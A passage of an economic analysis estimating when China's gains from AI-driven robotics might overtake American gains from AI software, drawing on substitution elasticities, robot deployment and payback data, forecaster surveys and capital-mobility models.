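The evidence for a low elasticity between tasks is indirect. Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also move a task from a person to a machine, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. They also cite the share of income that pays for computers, which in American business has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent since 2000, as one would expect if cheap computing cannot replace the other things production needs. According to Korinek and colleagues, the value of 0.5 comes from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations.

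Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* argues for a much higher elasticity. Roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, but GDP fell by only 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting a production function to data from that period gives an elasticity of 12.9, though the article advises taking the figure "with a huge grain of salt". A review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones suggests a value near 4, after correcting for journals' preference for lower results. On this view, 0.5 is a pessimistic lower bound taken from studies of food and other goods. With a hundred to a thousand times as many remote workers, American GDP would roughly double at an elasticity of 0.5 and grow more than tenfold at 10.

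The pandemic is weak evidence about the breakeven dates. Many people could do office jobs from home, which suggests that more work is cognitive than employers had assumed, but not that software could replace bricklayers or warehouse staff, most of whom kept going to work or stopped working. The evidence on skilled workers is more relevant, but education is a rough proxy, since nurses and site engineers are skilled and work with their hands. An elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work of around 0.5 seems the better starting point. If the true value is above one, both breakevens come later than in the baseline, because cognitive work takes a growing share of income and China's robots matter less.

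Bayesian Investor disputes Jones on different grounds. Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from his low elasticity rather than from his assumption about how quickly machines take over tasks. The two probably disagree about how wide a range of tasks AI will be able to do. If the same AI can soon do the remaining tasks too, it matters little how much those tasks would have held back the rest of the economy. The elasticity therefore affects the breakeven date most on the gradual path.

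People can also supply the missing physical work. In Epoch AI's calculation, half the remote workers whom AI displaces move to other jobs. If they didn't, American GDP at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise by about half instead of nearly doubling. In the two-country example, if half the Americans in cognitive occupations took up physical work and were as productive as the existing physical workers, the physical workforce would grow by 83 percent and the American cap would rise from 2.3 to about 3.3. This favours the United States, because China probably has fewer office workers relative to its workforce.

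However, the move would be slow. Korinek and colleagues calculate that only about one in seven Americans who find a job after being unemployed switches between cognitive and other occupations. They assume that switching would be even harder for displaced office workers if AI changed the economy quickly.

### How the invented numbers compare with real ones

The American shares in the example are close to published figures. Labour's 0.60 is the figure that Korinek and colleagues use, and Jones and Tonetti report an average of 0.65 for private business between 1950 and 2023. Splitting the 0.60 into cognitive and physical work is harder, and the result depends on how one counts:

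| What counts as cognitive | Cognitive part of labour income | Cognitive share of GDP | Physical share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar pay (Murugan and colleagues) | 74.2 percent | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Workers in cognitive occupations (Korinek and colleagues) | 62.4 percent | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Pay in jobs that people can do from home (Epoch AI) | 46 percent | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The example uses the white-collar figures rather than the headcount because the exponents in the formula are shares of income and office workers earn more than average. Korinek and colleagues can use a headcount because every worker in their model starts on the same wage.

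The third row fits the definition of cognitive work more closely. The 46 percent comes from a study by the economists Dingel and Neiman, who used surveys of working conditions to find which occupations people could do entirely from home. Epoch AI also had a language model, GPT-4o, sort the tasks in an American occupational database, and it classed 34 percent of them as remote. All five of the most important tasks were remote in only about 13 percent of occupations. Head teachers, for example, are white-collar workers, but software alone cannot do their job.

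The American cognitive share of 0.45 is therefore probably too high. If the home-working figure is right and China's cognitive share shrinks in the same proportion, the growth breakeven comes when robots add about 3.3 percent a year to American physical work, rather than 5.6 percent. That happens after 1.6 years on the rapid path and 6.5 years on the gradual one. Using the narrow definition for one country and the broad one for the other would be a worse mistake than using either for both.

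The Chinese shares have no comparable support. Jones and Tonetti find that in the United States capital earns 57 percent of income in farming and 43 percent in car making but only 20 percent in retail. A country with more farms and factories could therefore have a larger capital share, as the example assumes, though Chinese industries need not resemble American ones. The split between cognitive and physical work is a guess, but the breakeven is not very sensitive to it. Moving five points of China's GDP from physical to cognitive work raises the required r from 5.6 to 6.0 percent, and moving five points the other way lowers it to 5.3.

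The growth rates for cognitive work can be compared with the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, who multiply the share of work that AI affects, the share of that work on which people use it, and the saving from each use. In their extreme scenario, by 2030, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it for 60 percent of those tasks, and it cuts the cost by 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, or about 55 percent. If the whole saving falls on cognitive work and is spread over the years from mid-2026, the result is extra growth of nearly 11 percent a year. Their middle scenario, calculated the same way, gives about 2 percent. The example's 10 percent therefore assumes AI that changes the growth rate of the whole economy, and it would be far too high for today's office software.

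### GATE and other published models

No published model has quite this structure, but Epoch AI's GATE comes closest on the production side. It combines many labour tasks into a single quantity, with an elasticity of substitution below one, and then multiplies that quantity by capital and by a fixed factor such as land. The poor-substitutes version of the two-country model has the same two layers.

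The two-country model takes the growth of cognitive work as given, whereas GATE calculates it, along with the growth of capital. In GATE, investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. The resulting compute determines what fraction of tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each. Their output then funds more investment.

But GATE models a single world economy, in which one imaginary planner decides how much to consume and invest. It has no separate United States and China, so it cannot give a breakeven date between them. AI takes over tasks in order of the compute they need, whether they are cognitive or physical, and Epoch AI lists this among the model's limitations. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, acknowledge that GATE does not explicitly model the robots that manual work would require. Giving each country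 its own copy of GATE would therefore not solve the problem. The country with more compute would automate every kind of work first, and China's factories would count only as ordinary capital.

With GATE's default settings, the world economy can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho add three sources of friction: investors unsure how far automation can go, companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who cannot change jobs. With these frictions, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho consider the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI advises using the model for broad patterns, not precise figures. Because GATE leaves out robots, even its broad pattern probably overstates growth if physical tasks are automated last and need machines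 that take years to build.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, objected that it treats the elasticity as constant, although AI that starts by doing routine tasks for experienced staff may later manage or replace them. The objection applies equally to the two-country model. It matters little if breakeven comes three years after AI arrives, but a good deal if it comes after eleven or twenty-two. Golub also questioned whether an economy can accumulate digital workers, since it actually builds up algorithms and specialised equipment. The two-country model has the same weakness, because it adds work without accounting for who paid for the chips and robots that do it.

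*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025) simulates a single economy from 2025 to 2045, once with AI that only assists people and once with AI agents that can replace them. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. The difference depends most on how many agents a given amount of compute can run and how much the economy invests in compute. These two factors also underlie the 10 and 8 percent for cognitive work in the two-country example, so they deserve at least as much scrutiny as the shares.

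*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* covers both China and the United States and simulates many interacting agents. In its simulation, output grows fastest when AI produces on its own instead of collaborating with people. Such a simulation can include network effects that a formula leaves out, but tracing its result back to one assumption is much harder. With the two-country formula, anyone who disagrees with the breakeven date can find the number they dispute and replace it.

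## Setting the pace of robot deployment

Halving the robot ramp, k, doubles the wait for both breakevens in the two-country model, so k needs more care than most of the other numbers. It reflects several conditions. Robots have to be capable of the work and cheap enough to pay for themselves. Manufacturers have to build them in large numbers, developers need recordings of physical work to train them on, and employers have to adapt their sites. All of these conditions are met within about three years of transformative AI on the rapid path, while on the gradual path the slowest one delays deployment for about a decade.

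### What robots can do

Most factory robots are arms that repeat a programmed task, such as welding. A general-purpose robot would switch between tasks on instruction. Humanoids are the best-known attempt to build one. Their roughly human shape could let them use the stairs, doors and tools that people already use.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, in a proof of concept on a narrow task. If that rate applied to each part and the robot handled one part a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. A worker who took three minutes to fix each failure could then look after eight robots. Longer jobs are harder because a robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time at each of ten steps finishes the whole job only about two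 times in three.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is too unreliable for paid work, and a simulation leaves out worn joints and people walking past. But if models built mainly for cognitive work can also control a robot, some of the progress in software carries over to robots, and the lag between the two shrinks. This is probably the best recent evidence for rapid deployment.

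The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, is more cautious. Its *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026) reports that most humanoids still do specialised tasks and often need a person to control them remotely. The main obstacles it lists are safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case. IFR expects no mass adoption of humanoids in homes or as universal factory helpers in the near or medium term. It expects industrial arms to remain the backbone of manufacturing because they are faster and accurate to within a millimetre. Many IFR members sell those arms, and IFR does not assume transformative AI, so the forecast is better evidence of where deployment starts than of how fast it would then grow.

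Training data could hold up progress longer than hardware does. Developers trained language models on text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable record of how hard a hand grips a cable or a wet plate. Many of the humanoids sold in 2025 therefore did no productive work. Research institutions and companies bought them to generate data for AI models, as IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Carmakers were running pilots with at most a few dozen robots in a plant.

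Deployment could then speed itself up. Luo Jianlan, chief scientist at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, told China Daily (2026) that every additional robot at work produces valuable data for training better models. Luo has a commercial interest in this claim, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would favour whichever country first puts large numbers of robots to work. Better simulation would weaken this effect, since a developer with enough compute could then generate much of the data without robots.

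### When a robot pays for itself

An employer's simplest test is the payback time, the time a robot takes to save its cost in wages. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock saves $720 a day and pays for itself in 42 days. If every robot paid for itself that quickly, demand would be nearly unlimited and k would depend only on how fast factories could build robots.

Less generous inputs give quite a different result. The table below uses an illustrative Chinese labour cost of $6 an hour. In the second row, the robot works at half a person's speed for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, so it does what a person would do in 2,400 hours. The third row adds $30,000 for installing the robot and adapting the workplace, and $6,000 a year for upkeep.

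| Assumption | Payback at $30 an hour | Payback at $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed, around the clock | 42 days | 7 months |
| Half speed, 16 hours a day, 300 days a year | 5 months | 25 months |
| The same, with installation and upkeep | 11 months | 7.1 years |

An American employer would still buy the robot in the last row, but a Chinese employer probably would not, because the robot might wear out before it had paid for itself. To match the American payback time of 11 months, the robot and its installation together would have to cost about $7,600 in China, roughly an eighth of the American cost. This difference is larger than the fivefold wage gap because upkeep takes a much larger share of the savings in China.

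Chinese prices may be moving in that direction. Some Chinese humanoids sell for less than $5,000, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Overtakes Japan as Global Leader in Robotics*. At that price, with another $5,000 for installation, the payback time in China falls to 14 months. However, these robots may not be able to work a full shift, and a robot that mainly walks and gestures saves no wages.

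If a remotely controlled robot works at half a person's speed, a local operator has to run two at once to cover their own pay, whatever the local wage. But if an operator abroad who earns $6 an hour controls a robot in an American warehouse, the employer replaces $15 of labour an hour for $6. Robots that still need people could therefore spread first in high-wage countries, which would delay the breakeven.

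Installation is the item most likely to determine whether deployment is rapid or gradual. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, IFR's statistical yearbook, notes that only a small share of companies use robots. Smaller firms often lack the engineering skills to fit a robot into their process, and they depend on system integrators, specialist companies that design and install the whole set-up. Müller finds that these integrators are often the bottleneck. A humanoid that could walk into an existing workplace would remove most of the installation cost, which would cut the Chinese payback time in the third row of the table from 7.1 to 3.6 years. If each site still needs its own safety review, fixtures and software, the number of integrators limits how fast deployment can grow, even when robots are cheap and plentiful.

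Renting robots lets employers avoid the upfront cost of buying them. IFR reports that suppliers of transport and logistics robots increasingly rent them out, and that renting is already the dominant business model in the United States. A firm can compare an hourly rent with an hourly wage, and the supplier carries the risk that the robot breaks down or becomes obsolete.

### Robots already at work

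IFR's counts of industrial robots are the best data on deployment so far:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,190 | 393,700 |
| Installed in 2024 | 295,000 | 34,200 |
| Installed in 2025 | 354,000 | almost 38,500 |
| Growth in installations, 2025 | 20 percent | 12 percent |
| Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2024 | 166 | 307 |

China installed 59 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). The American stock of industrial robots grew by 3 percent in 2024, according to IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025), while Müller reports that the Chinese stock has grown by 21 percent a year since 2019.

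The last row of the table has been revised substantially. In the foreword to its 2025 yearbook, IFR (2025) gave China 567 robots per 10,000 factory workers, far ahead of the United States. After China's statistics bureau updated its labour data, IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* lowered the figure to 166. The number of robots did not change, but the implied number of factory workers rose from about 36 million to about 122 million. Older articles that describe Chinese factories as more automated than American ones rely on the higher figure.

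Counts of conventional robots are weak evidence about general-purpose ones. Electronics and car makers bought 47 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, because they make millions of identical items in predictable settings. Most physical work is more varied. Builders, cleaners, cooks and drivers face constantly changing situations, and hardly any of them work beside an industrial robot. The counts also leave out how many hours each machine runs and what it can do. But they do show which country has the technicians and the suppliers of motors, gears and sensors that a robot boom would need.

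Data on humanoids are much thinner. IFR counts about 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025, including only robots taller than 140 centimetres for commercial and professional use. China Daily reports about 13,000 that year, and IFR's stricter definition may explain much of the difference. Both figures are far below the more than 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, according to The Straits Times.

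China's government has supported robot making for a decade. *拡大する中国ロボット産業*, by 太田, an economist at Meijo University in Japan, divides the policy into stages. From 2015, the Made in China 2025 programme set a target for Chinese firms to supply 70 percent of the country's robots, and local governments competed to subsidise robots and build industrial parks. After 2020, the emphasis moved to technological independence, and since about 2023 it has moved from hardware to complete systems that combine robots with AI control and cloud software.

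The results are large but uneven. A decade ago, China imported nearly three-quarters of its industrial robots, according to CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* Its output of them grew by 14 percent in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025, but Chinese firms' share of new installations fell from 57 to 55 percent in 2025, still short of the target. World Trade Scanner reports that China now makes most key components itself, whereas 太田 finds that it still depends on foreign suppliers for core technology such as speed reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. 太田's account is more specific, and a shortage of these gears would slow the deployment of humanoids in particular, since each one has many joints.

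According to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts robotics at the centre of Chinese industry and directs AI research towards physical applications. But IFR interprets the plan as placing the commercialisation of humanoids towards the end of that period. If transformative AI arrived before then, Chinese factories would probably not yet be making humanoids on a large scale.

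### How many robots each path needs

Converting the ramp into a number of robots allows a comparison with actual production. If physical workers are the 37.6 percent of American workers outside Korinek and colleagues' cognitive occupations, the United States has about 64 million of them. China has no comparable count, so this calculation assumes that half of its 770 million workers, or 385 million people, do physical work.

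Conventional robots have ramped up far more slowly than either path requires. China installed 59,000 more of them in 2025 than in 2024. If each does the work of three people, one on each shift, the increase raised the yearly growth of Chinese physical work by about 0.05 percentage points. In the two-country example, that growth rate rises by 1 point a year on the gradual path and by 4 points on the rapid one. The American ramp is similarly slow, about 25 times slower than the gradual path. If both countries kept ramping up at these rates, the growth breakeven would be more than two centuries away.

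The output of new kinds of machine, however, tends to grow by a percentage each year rather than by a fixed amount. At the growth breakeven in the example, robots are adding 5.6 percent a year to physical work in the United States and 11.1 percent in China. If each robot does one person's work, this takes about 3.6 million new robots that year in the United States and 43 million in China. The total is about 39 times the 1.2 million humanoids that Bank of America expects for 2030.

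If transformative AI arrives in 2030 and production starts from that level, robot output has to grow at these rates to reach the breakeven on time:

| Work done by each robot | Rapid path (2.8 years) | Gradual path (11.1 years) |
|---|---|---|
| One person's | 3.7-fold every year | 39 percent a year |
| Three people's | 2.5-fold every year | 26 percent a year |

Sales of some existing robots have grown at close to the gradual rates. Sales of robots for professional services such as deliveries and cleaning rose by 24 percent in 2025, and sales of household robots rose by 37 percent to 34.2 million, according to IFR. Manufacturers can therefore build tens of millions of robots a year, although most household robots are simple machines. Chinese installations of industrial robots grew by 20 percent. Each of these figures covers a single year, and the gradual path needs such growth for eleven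 years in a row. Growth usually slows as an industry gets larger. IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) forecasts that the Chinese market will grow by only 5 to 10 percent a year until 2029.

The robot data don't support output multiplying by 2.5 to 3.7 a year from a base of a million. Bank of America's forecast for humanoids comes closest. It implies a thirteenfold jump in 2026, but from only 7,000 robots, and then growth of about 91 percent a year to 2030. If that growth continued after 2030, output would reach the breakeven level in 4 years if each robot does the work of three people, or 6 years if each does the work of one. That corresponds to a k of about 0.010 to 0.014.

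A k of 0.005 is therefore a reasonable estimate for the fastest robot markets so far, and about 0.01 is reasonable for a humanoid boom that goes as well as investors hope. A k of 0.02 needs something that has not happened yet, most likely robots doing much of the work of building other robots. It still belongs in the estimate as a fast case, because AI that can do nearly all cognitive work would also speed up the design of robots and the factories that make them. However, showing the fast and gradual paths side by side does not mean they are equally likely.

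### What forecasters expect

Economists give fast AI progress a low but significant probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 560 people conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The sample included 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists in AI business or policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records, and about 400 members of the general public. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to the survey's rapid scenario, which includes highly capable robots.

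The breakeven date is counted from the arrival of transformative AI, so the relevant figure is the probability of the rapid path given that arrival, which the 14 percent does not measure. An economist who thinks transformative AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving, and that the rapid scenario could not happen without it, should put the chance of that scenario at 47 percent (14/30) once it does arrive. But the scenario describes what robots can do, while k also depends on how many of them firms buy, so the chance of the rapid path has to be lower than 47 percent, possibly much lower. The survey also ended before the robot results of November 2026.

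田村, 山口 and colleagues at the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) estimate in *AI活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？* that generative AI will raise Japan's labour productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points a year over the next ten years. Adding physical AI, meaning AI that controls machines such as robots, raises the figure to 0.9 points, and faster uptake raises it to 1.5. They expect generative AI to replace mainly clerical work, and physical AI to replace mainly carrying, cleaning and packing.

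Robots therefore contribute about 0.4 points a year in the middle case. In the two-country example, they also add an average of about 0.4 points a year in the United States over the first ten years of the gradual path, compared with 1.5 on the rapid path. The match is rough because the Japanese estimate measures output per worker and assumes AI that falls well short of transforming the economy. But a similar robot effect from such AI suggests that k of 0.005 is not especially low.

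Long-range forecasts of the US and Chinese economies mostly leave robots out. The Japan Center for Economic Research, a think tank in Tokyo, projected in March 2025 that the United States would still have the largest economy in 2075 and China the second-largest, according to Arab News Japan (2025). The forecast covers 83 economies and includes gains from AI, mainly in information services, finance and insurance. These industries do mostly cognitive work, so the forecast is closer to a software-only scenario than to either robot path. It suggests that China may never overtake the United States in size, but it does not show which country would gain more from robots.

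The centre's December 2025 forecast, reported in Asia Business Daily's *China's Growth Rate to Average 4.1% Over Next Five Years*, shows Chinese growth slowing to 3.5 percent a year in 2031 to 2035 and to 2.8 percent in 2036 to 2040 as the population shrinks. Before using these figures as a no-AI path for China, an analyst should find out how much AI they include, because the centre's March forecast already contained gains from AI. Otherwise the model could count part of the gain twice or subtract it by mistake.

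A shrinking population also raises the value of each robot. If China's physical workforce shrank by 1 percent a year for eleven years, the proportional increase from a given number of robots would be about 12 percent larger than if the workforce had stayed the same size. This effect would bring the breakeven slightly closer, even though the smaller workforce would leave China poorer. *The Global Transition*, a study of how ageing and AI affect economic power up to 2100, finds that replacing the United Nations' 2017 population projections with those of 2024, which are particularly pessimistic about Chinese births, lowers world GDP in 2100 by 10 percent and greatly changes the long-run balance of economic power.

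### Whether the United States could catch up

So far k has set the pace of deployment in both countries, with robots adding twice as much to physical work in China as in the United States. That ratio matters as much as k, and the installation data support several values for it.

In 2025, China installed 9.2 times as many industrial robots as the United States, but it has about six times as many physical workers, so it installed about 1.5 times as many per physical worker. Per 10,000 factory workers, China installed 29 robots and the United States 30. China's lead per physical worker therefore comes from having a larger share of those workers in factories, and it would probably shrink once robots moved into kitchens, hospitals and building sites.

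Net growth favours China much more. American firms installed 34,200 robots in 2024, but their stock rose by only about 11,500, because most of the new machines replaced old ones. On that basis, China has been adding about 3.6 times as many robots per physical worker. The breakeven date changes as follows:

| Robots' addition to physical work in China, relative to the United States | Basis | Growth breakeven, rapid path | Growth breakeven, gradual path |
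|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | Net growth per physical worker | 1.3 years | 5.4 years |
| 2 times | Two-country example | 2.8 years | 11.1 years |
| 1.5 times | New robots per physical worker | 4.2 years | 16.7 years |
| Equal | New robots per factory worker | 8.3 years | 33.3 years |

In their first years, few general-purpose robots will replace worn-out ones, so new installations are a better guide to the pace of deployment than net growth. The example's ratio of 2 is therefore somewhat generous to China, and 1.5 is easier to defend.

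American employers also have more reason to buy robots, because each one saves wages five times as high in the payback example. To match China's 11.1 percent at the growth breakeven, the United States would need about 7 million new robots that year. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $210 billion, or only about 0.7 percent of American GDP in 2026. China's 43 million would cost $1.3 trillion at the same price, about 6 percent of its GDP at market exchange rates, and a third as much if Chinese factories could make them for $10,000. With equal robot growth in the two countries, AI would still add more to growth in the United States than in China that year, and the breakeven would move to the last row of the table.

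Supply is the harder problem for the United States. It imports most of its industrial robots from Japan and Europe and has many system integrators but few robot makers, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). In 2025, all countries other than China installed only about 250,000 industrial robots. Reaching 7 million a year without Chinese suppliers would mean building a new industry in the same few years that China expanded its own.

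Buying robots from China would be faster, and they would still add to American output. If a $5,000 Chinese humanoid could do the work in the payback example, an American employer who paid $30,000 to install it would recover the cost in about six months. An American ban on Chinese robots, for fear of spying or sabotage, would prevent these purchases. So would a Chinese export ban, which Beijing might consider if robots became as important as its rare earths.

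America could also build its own robots. Two of the five leading humanoid makers named by China Daily, Tesla and Figure AI, are American, so the country already has a base in humanoids, though it has almost none in industrial arms. American robot installations recovered in 2025, and the United States passed Japan to become the second-largest market. IFR also reports a push for a national robotics strategy like the one China adopted ten years ago. Chinese firms needed about a decade to raise their share of their home market from 28 to 57 percent. If an American industry started in 2027 and grew at the same speed, it would come too late to affect the breakeven date under rapid deployment but early enough to delay it under gradual deployment.

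## Setting how freely capital moves

So far, the two-country model has assumed that ordinary capital, such as warehouses and lorries, grows as it would without AI. It would probably grow faster, because when software and robots do more work, each warehouse and lorry becomes more productive and investors want to build more of them. How many more each country gets depends partly on whether it can draw on other countries' savings.

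### Two extremes

Capital mobility is the ease with which savings cross borders. If there is none, each country invests only its own savings. A boom in the United States then raises the return on capital there, but Chinese savers cannot invest in it and earn a lower return at home. If capital moves freely, savings cross borders until they earn the same return in both countries. American firms can then borrow Chinese savings, and Chinese firms have to pay investors as much as American firms do. Real economies lie somewhere between these extremes.

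Suppose the United States and China have equal capital stocks, AI does not raise saving, and money moves freely between them. When AI arrives, software directly adds 4.5 percentage points to American growth and 2 points to Chinese growth. Returns on capital rise faster in the United States, so about 2.2 percent of China's capital moves there over the first year, which makes returns equal again. Buildings cannot move, but Chinese owners can replace fewer of them and lend the money abroad. The inflow raises AI's total contribution to American growth to 5.4 points, and the outflow cuts its contribution to Chinese growth to 1.0 point.

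The breakeven dates do not depend on how freely capital moves. The flow of capital depends on the gap between the two countries' direct gains, so it stops when the gap closes, after 2.8 years on the rapid path, and then reverses towards China. Moving a fixed amount of capital only enlarges the lead of whichever country is ahead. On the gradual path, the accumulated American lead peaks at about 24 points instead of 14.

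### When AI brings in new capital

Higher returns may also persuade people to save more. The simplest assumption is that capital grows as fast as output, which is roughly what happens over long periods. Extra output then pays for extra capital, which produces more output, and so on. With a as the capital share:

AI's yearly addition to growth = direct gain ÷ (1 − a)

The multiplier is 1.67 for the United States, where the capital share is 0.40, and 1.82 for China, where it is 0.45. At AI's arrival the additions become 7.5 and 3.6 points, and the growth breakeven moves forward to 2.3 years on the rapid path and 9.2 on the gradual one. The date moves only because China's multiplier is larger. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) calibrates to IMF data on capital stocks and obtains capital shares of 34 percent for the United States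 and 38 percent for China. Both shares are lower than in the example, but the gap between them is about the same.

The investment needed at the growth breakeven would strain the world's savings. At that point, AI adds about 8.7 percentage points to annual output growth in each country. Benzell and colleagues put the capital stock at about three times GDP in both countries, so keeping it at that ratio would take extra investment of about 26 percent of GDP. Together, the two countries would need roughly $14 trillion a year at market exchange rates, or 11 percent of world output.

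Investors would therefore ask for more. The cost of capital is the return they require, and for a firm deciding what to build it also includes wear. When the cost rises by 1 percent, firms use about 1 percent less capital for each unit of output, so:

AI's yearly addition to growth = (direct gain − a × yearly rise in the cost of capital) ÷ (1 − a)

If the cost rises by 5 percent a year, for example from 10 percent to 10.5 percent and then to about 11 percent, the growth breakeven moves back to 2.75 years on the rapid path and 11 years on the gradual one.

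| Assumption about capital | Growth breakeven, rapid path | Level breakeven, rapid path | Growth breakeven, gradual path | Level breakeven, gradual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on its no-AI path | 2.8 years | 5.6 years | 11.1 years | 22.2 years |
| Grows with output | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 9.2 years | 18.4 years |
| Grows with output, but its cost rises 5 percent a year | 2.75 years | 5.5 years | 11.0 years | 22.0 years |

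The last row almost matches the top one because AI's direct gain is about 5.3 points at the breakeven, so a 5 percent rise in cost removes nearly all the extra demand for capital. Before the breakeven, China loses more from the higher cost because it uses more capital. Each 1 percent rise takes 0.82 points off Chinese growth and 0.67 points off American growth. Just after AI arrives, China grows about half a point a year more slowly than it would without AI. This slowdown lasts two or three months on the rapid path and about ten months on the gradual one.

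A 5 percent yearly rise in the cost of capital is reasonable for about a decade. In the simulation by Benzell and colleagues, transformative AI raises the world return on capital in 2050 from 2.8 percent to 7.4 percent. Adding 5 points for depreciation to both figures makes the total cost of capital about 59 percent higher with transformative AI than without it. A 5 percent yearly rise would produce that increase in nine or ten years. Over the 22 years to the level breakeven under gradual deployment, the same pace would nearly triple the cost, which seems too much.

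### The strongest case for the United States

In the two-country example, then, the treatment of capital moves the growth breakeven by no more than two years. *The Global Transition*, by Benzell and colleagues and published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reaches a result far more favourable to the United States. It divides the world into 17 regions, with the United States and China each a separate region. People in the model work, save for retirement and live for up to 100 years. Capital moves freely, so the return on capital is the same everywhere before tax differences.

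Each year, each region chooses between its 2017 production method and the newest automated one, which uses more capital and a larger proportion of highly skilled labour. The scenarios differ in how fast the newest method changes. Under business as usual, capital's share of American income rises from 34 percent in 2017 to 37 percent in 2050, as past trends suggest. Under what Benzell and colleagues call transformative AI, it reaches 60 percent. They define transformative AI by income shares, so the definition has no separate dates for cognitive and physical work.

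Using the United Nations' 2024 population projections, they find that the United States produces 14.4 percent of world GDP in 2100 under business as usual and China 14.9 percent. With transformative AI the shares are 25.3 and 16.9 percent. The gains in output, in trillions of 2017 dollars, are even more lopsided:

| Year | US GDP, business as usual | US GDP, transformative AI | US gain | Chinese GDP, business as usual | Chinese GDP, transformative AI | Chinese gain |
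|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 46.0 | 87.5 | 90 percent | 61.9 | 51.2 | −17 percent |
| 2075 | 73.2 | 152.7 | 109 percent | 85.5 | 98.8 | 16 percent |
| 2100 | 110.7 | 238.0 | 115 percent | 114.6 | 159.6 | 39 percent |

There is no level breakeven before 2100, but even in this model there is a growth breakeven, which isn't visible in the world shares. Between 2050 and 2075, transformative AI adds about 1.3 percentage points a year to Chinese growth and 0.4 to American growth, and China's gain stays larger for the rest of the century. China doesn't reach a level breakeven by 2100 because its larger gains start too late and it is too far behind by then.

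World output in 2050 is only 2 percent higher than under business as usual, so most of the early American gain comes from investment that would otherwise have gone to other countries. Savings do not rise to meet the demand for investment, because households that expect to be richer later spend more now. By 2100 capital has accumulated and world output is 23 percent higher.

### What population changes

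The near-parity under business as usual comes from demographics. In 2017 the United Nations projected that China would have 1.03 billion people in 2100, but its 2024 projection is about 0.64 billion. The UN expects immigration to raise the American population from 345 million to 421 million. The US Census Bureau also projects a steep decline in China's population, according to Axios' *China on track for massive population decline* (2025).

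With the 2017 population projections, China produces 29.5 percent of world output in 2100 under transformative AI and the United States 20.3 percent, which reverses the order above. The gains from AI change little. In 2100 they are 110 percent for the United States and 34 percent for China with the older projections, compared with 115 and 39 percent with the newer ones. The choice of population projection therefore strongly affects which economy is larger but has very little effect on which one gains more from AI.

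American immigration matters as much as Chinese births. If immigration had ended in 2025, the US share in 2100 under business as usual would be 9.2 percent and China's 15.9 percent. Benzell and colleagues note that current US policy may lead the United Nations to lower its migration forecast.

### Why cheap labour delays adoption

Chinese output falls at first because China does not adopt the newest method until 2042, compared with 2024 under business as usual. It adopts later because, as in the robot payback example, replacing labour with capital is profitable only where labour is expensive relative to capital.

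A firm can compare what one unit of output costs under each method. Suppose capital accounts for 40 percent of costs under the old method and 60 percent under the new one, and the new method is 10 percent cheaper at American prices. If American wages and the American cost of capital both equal 1, then:

cost of new method ÷ cost of old method = 0.9 × (cost of capital ÷ wage)⁰·²

In the United States, the new method costs 0.9 times as much as the old one, so firms switch. Suppose capital costs the same in China but the wage is a fifth of the American one, about where Benzell and colleagues start it in 2017. The cost ratio is then 0.9 × 5⁰·², or 1.24, where the exponent is the rise in capital's share from 0.4 to 0.6. The new method costs Chinese firms 24 percent more than the old one, so they don't switch until their wages reach 59 percent of American wages.

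If the American boom raises the cost of capital by half in both countries, the American ratio rises to 0.98 and American firms still switch. But Chinese wages now have to reach 89 percent of the American level. If they gain on American wages by 5 percent a year, the Chinese switch comes after 22 years at the original cost of capital and after about 30 at the higher one. American adoption therefore delays Chinese adoption, through the price of capital. (Benzell and colleagues compare output under the two methods rather than cost, but the same two prices drive both comparisons.)

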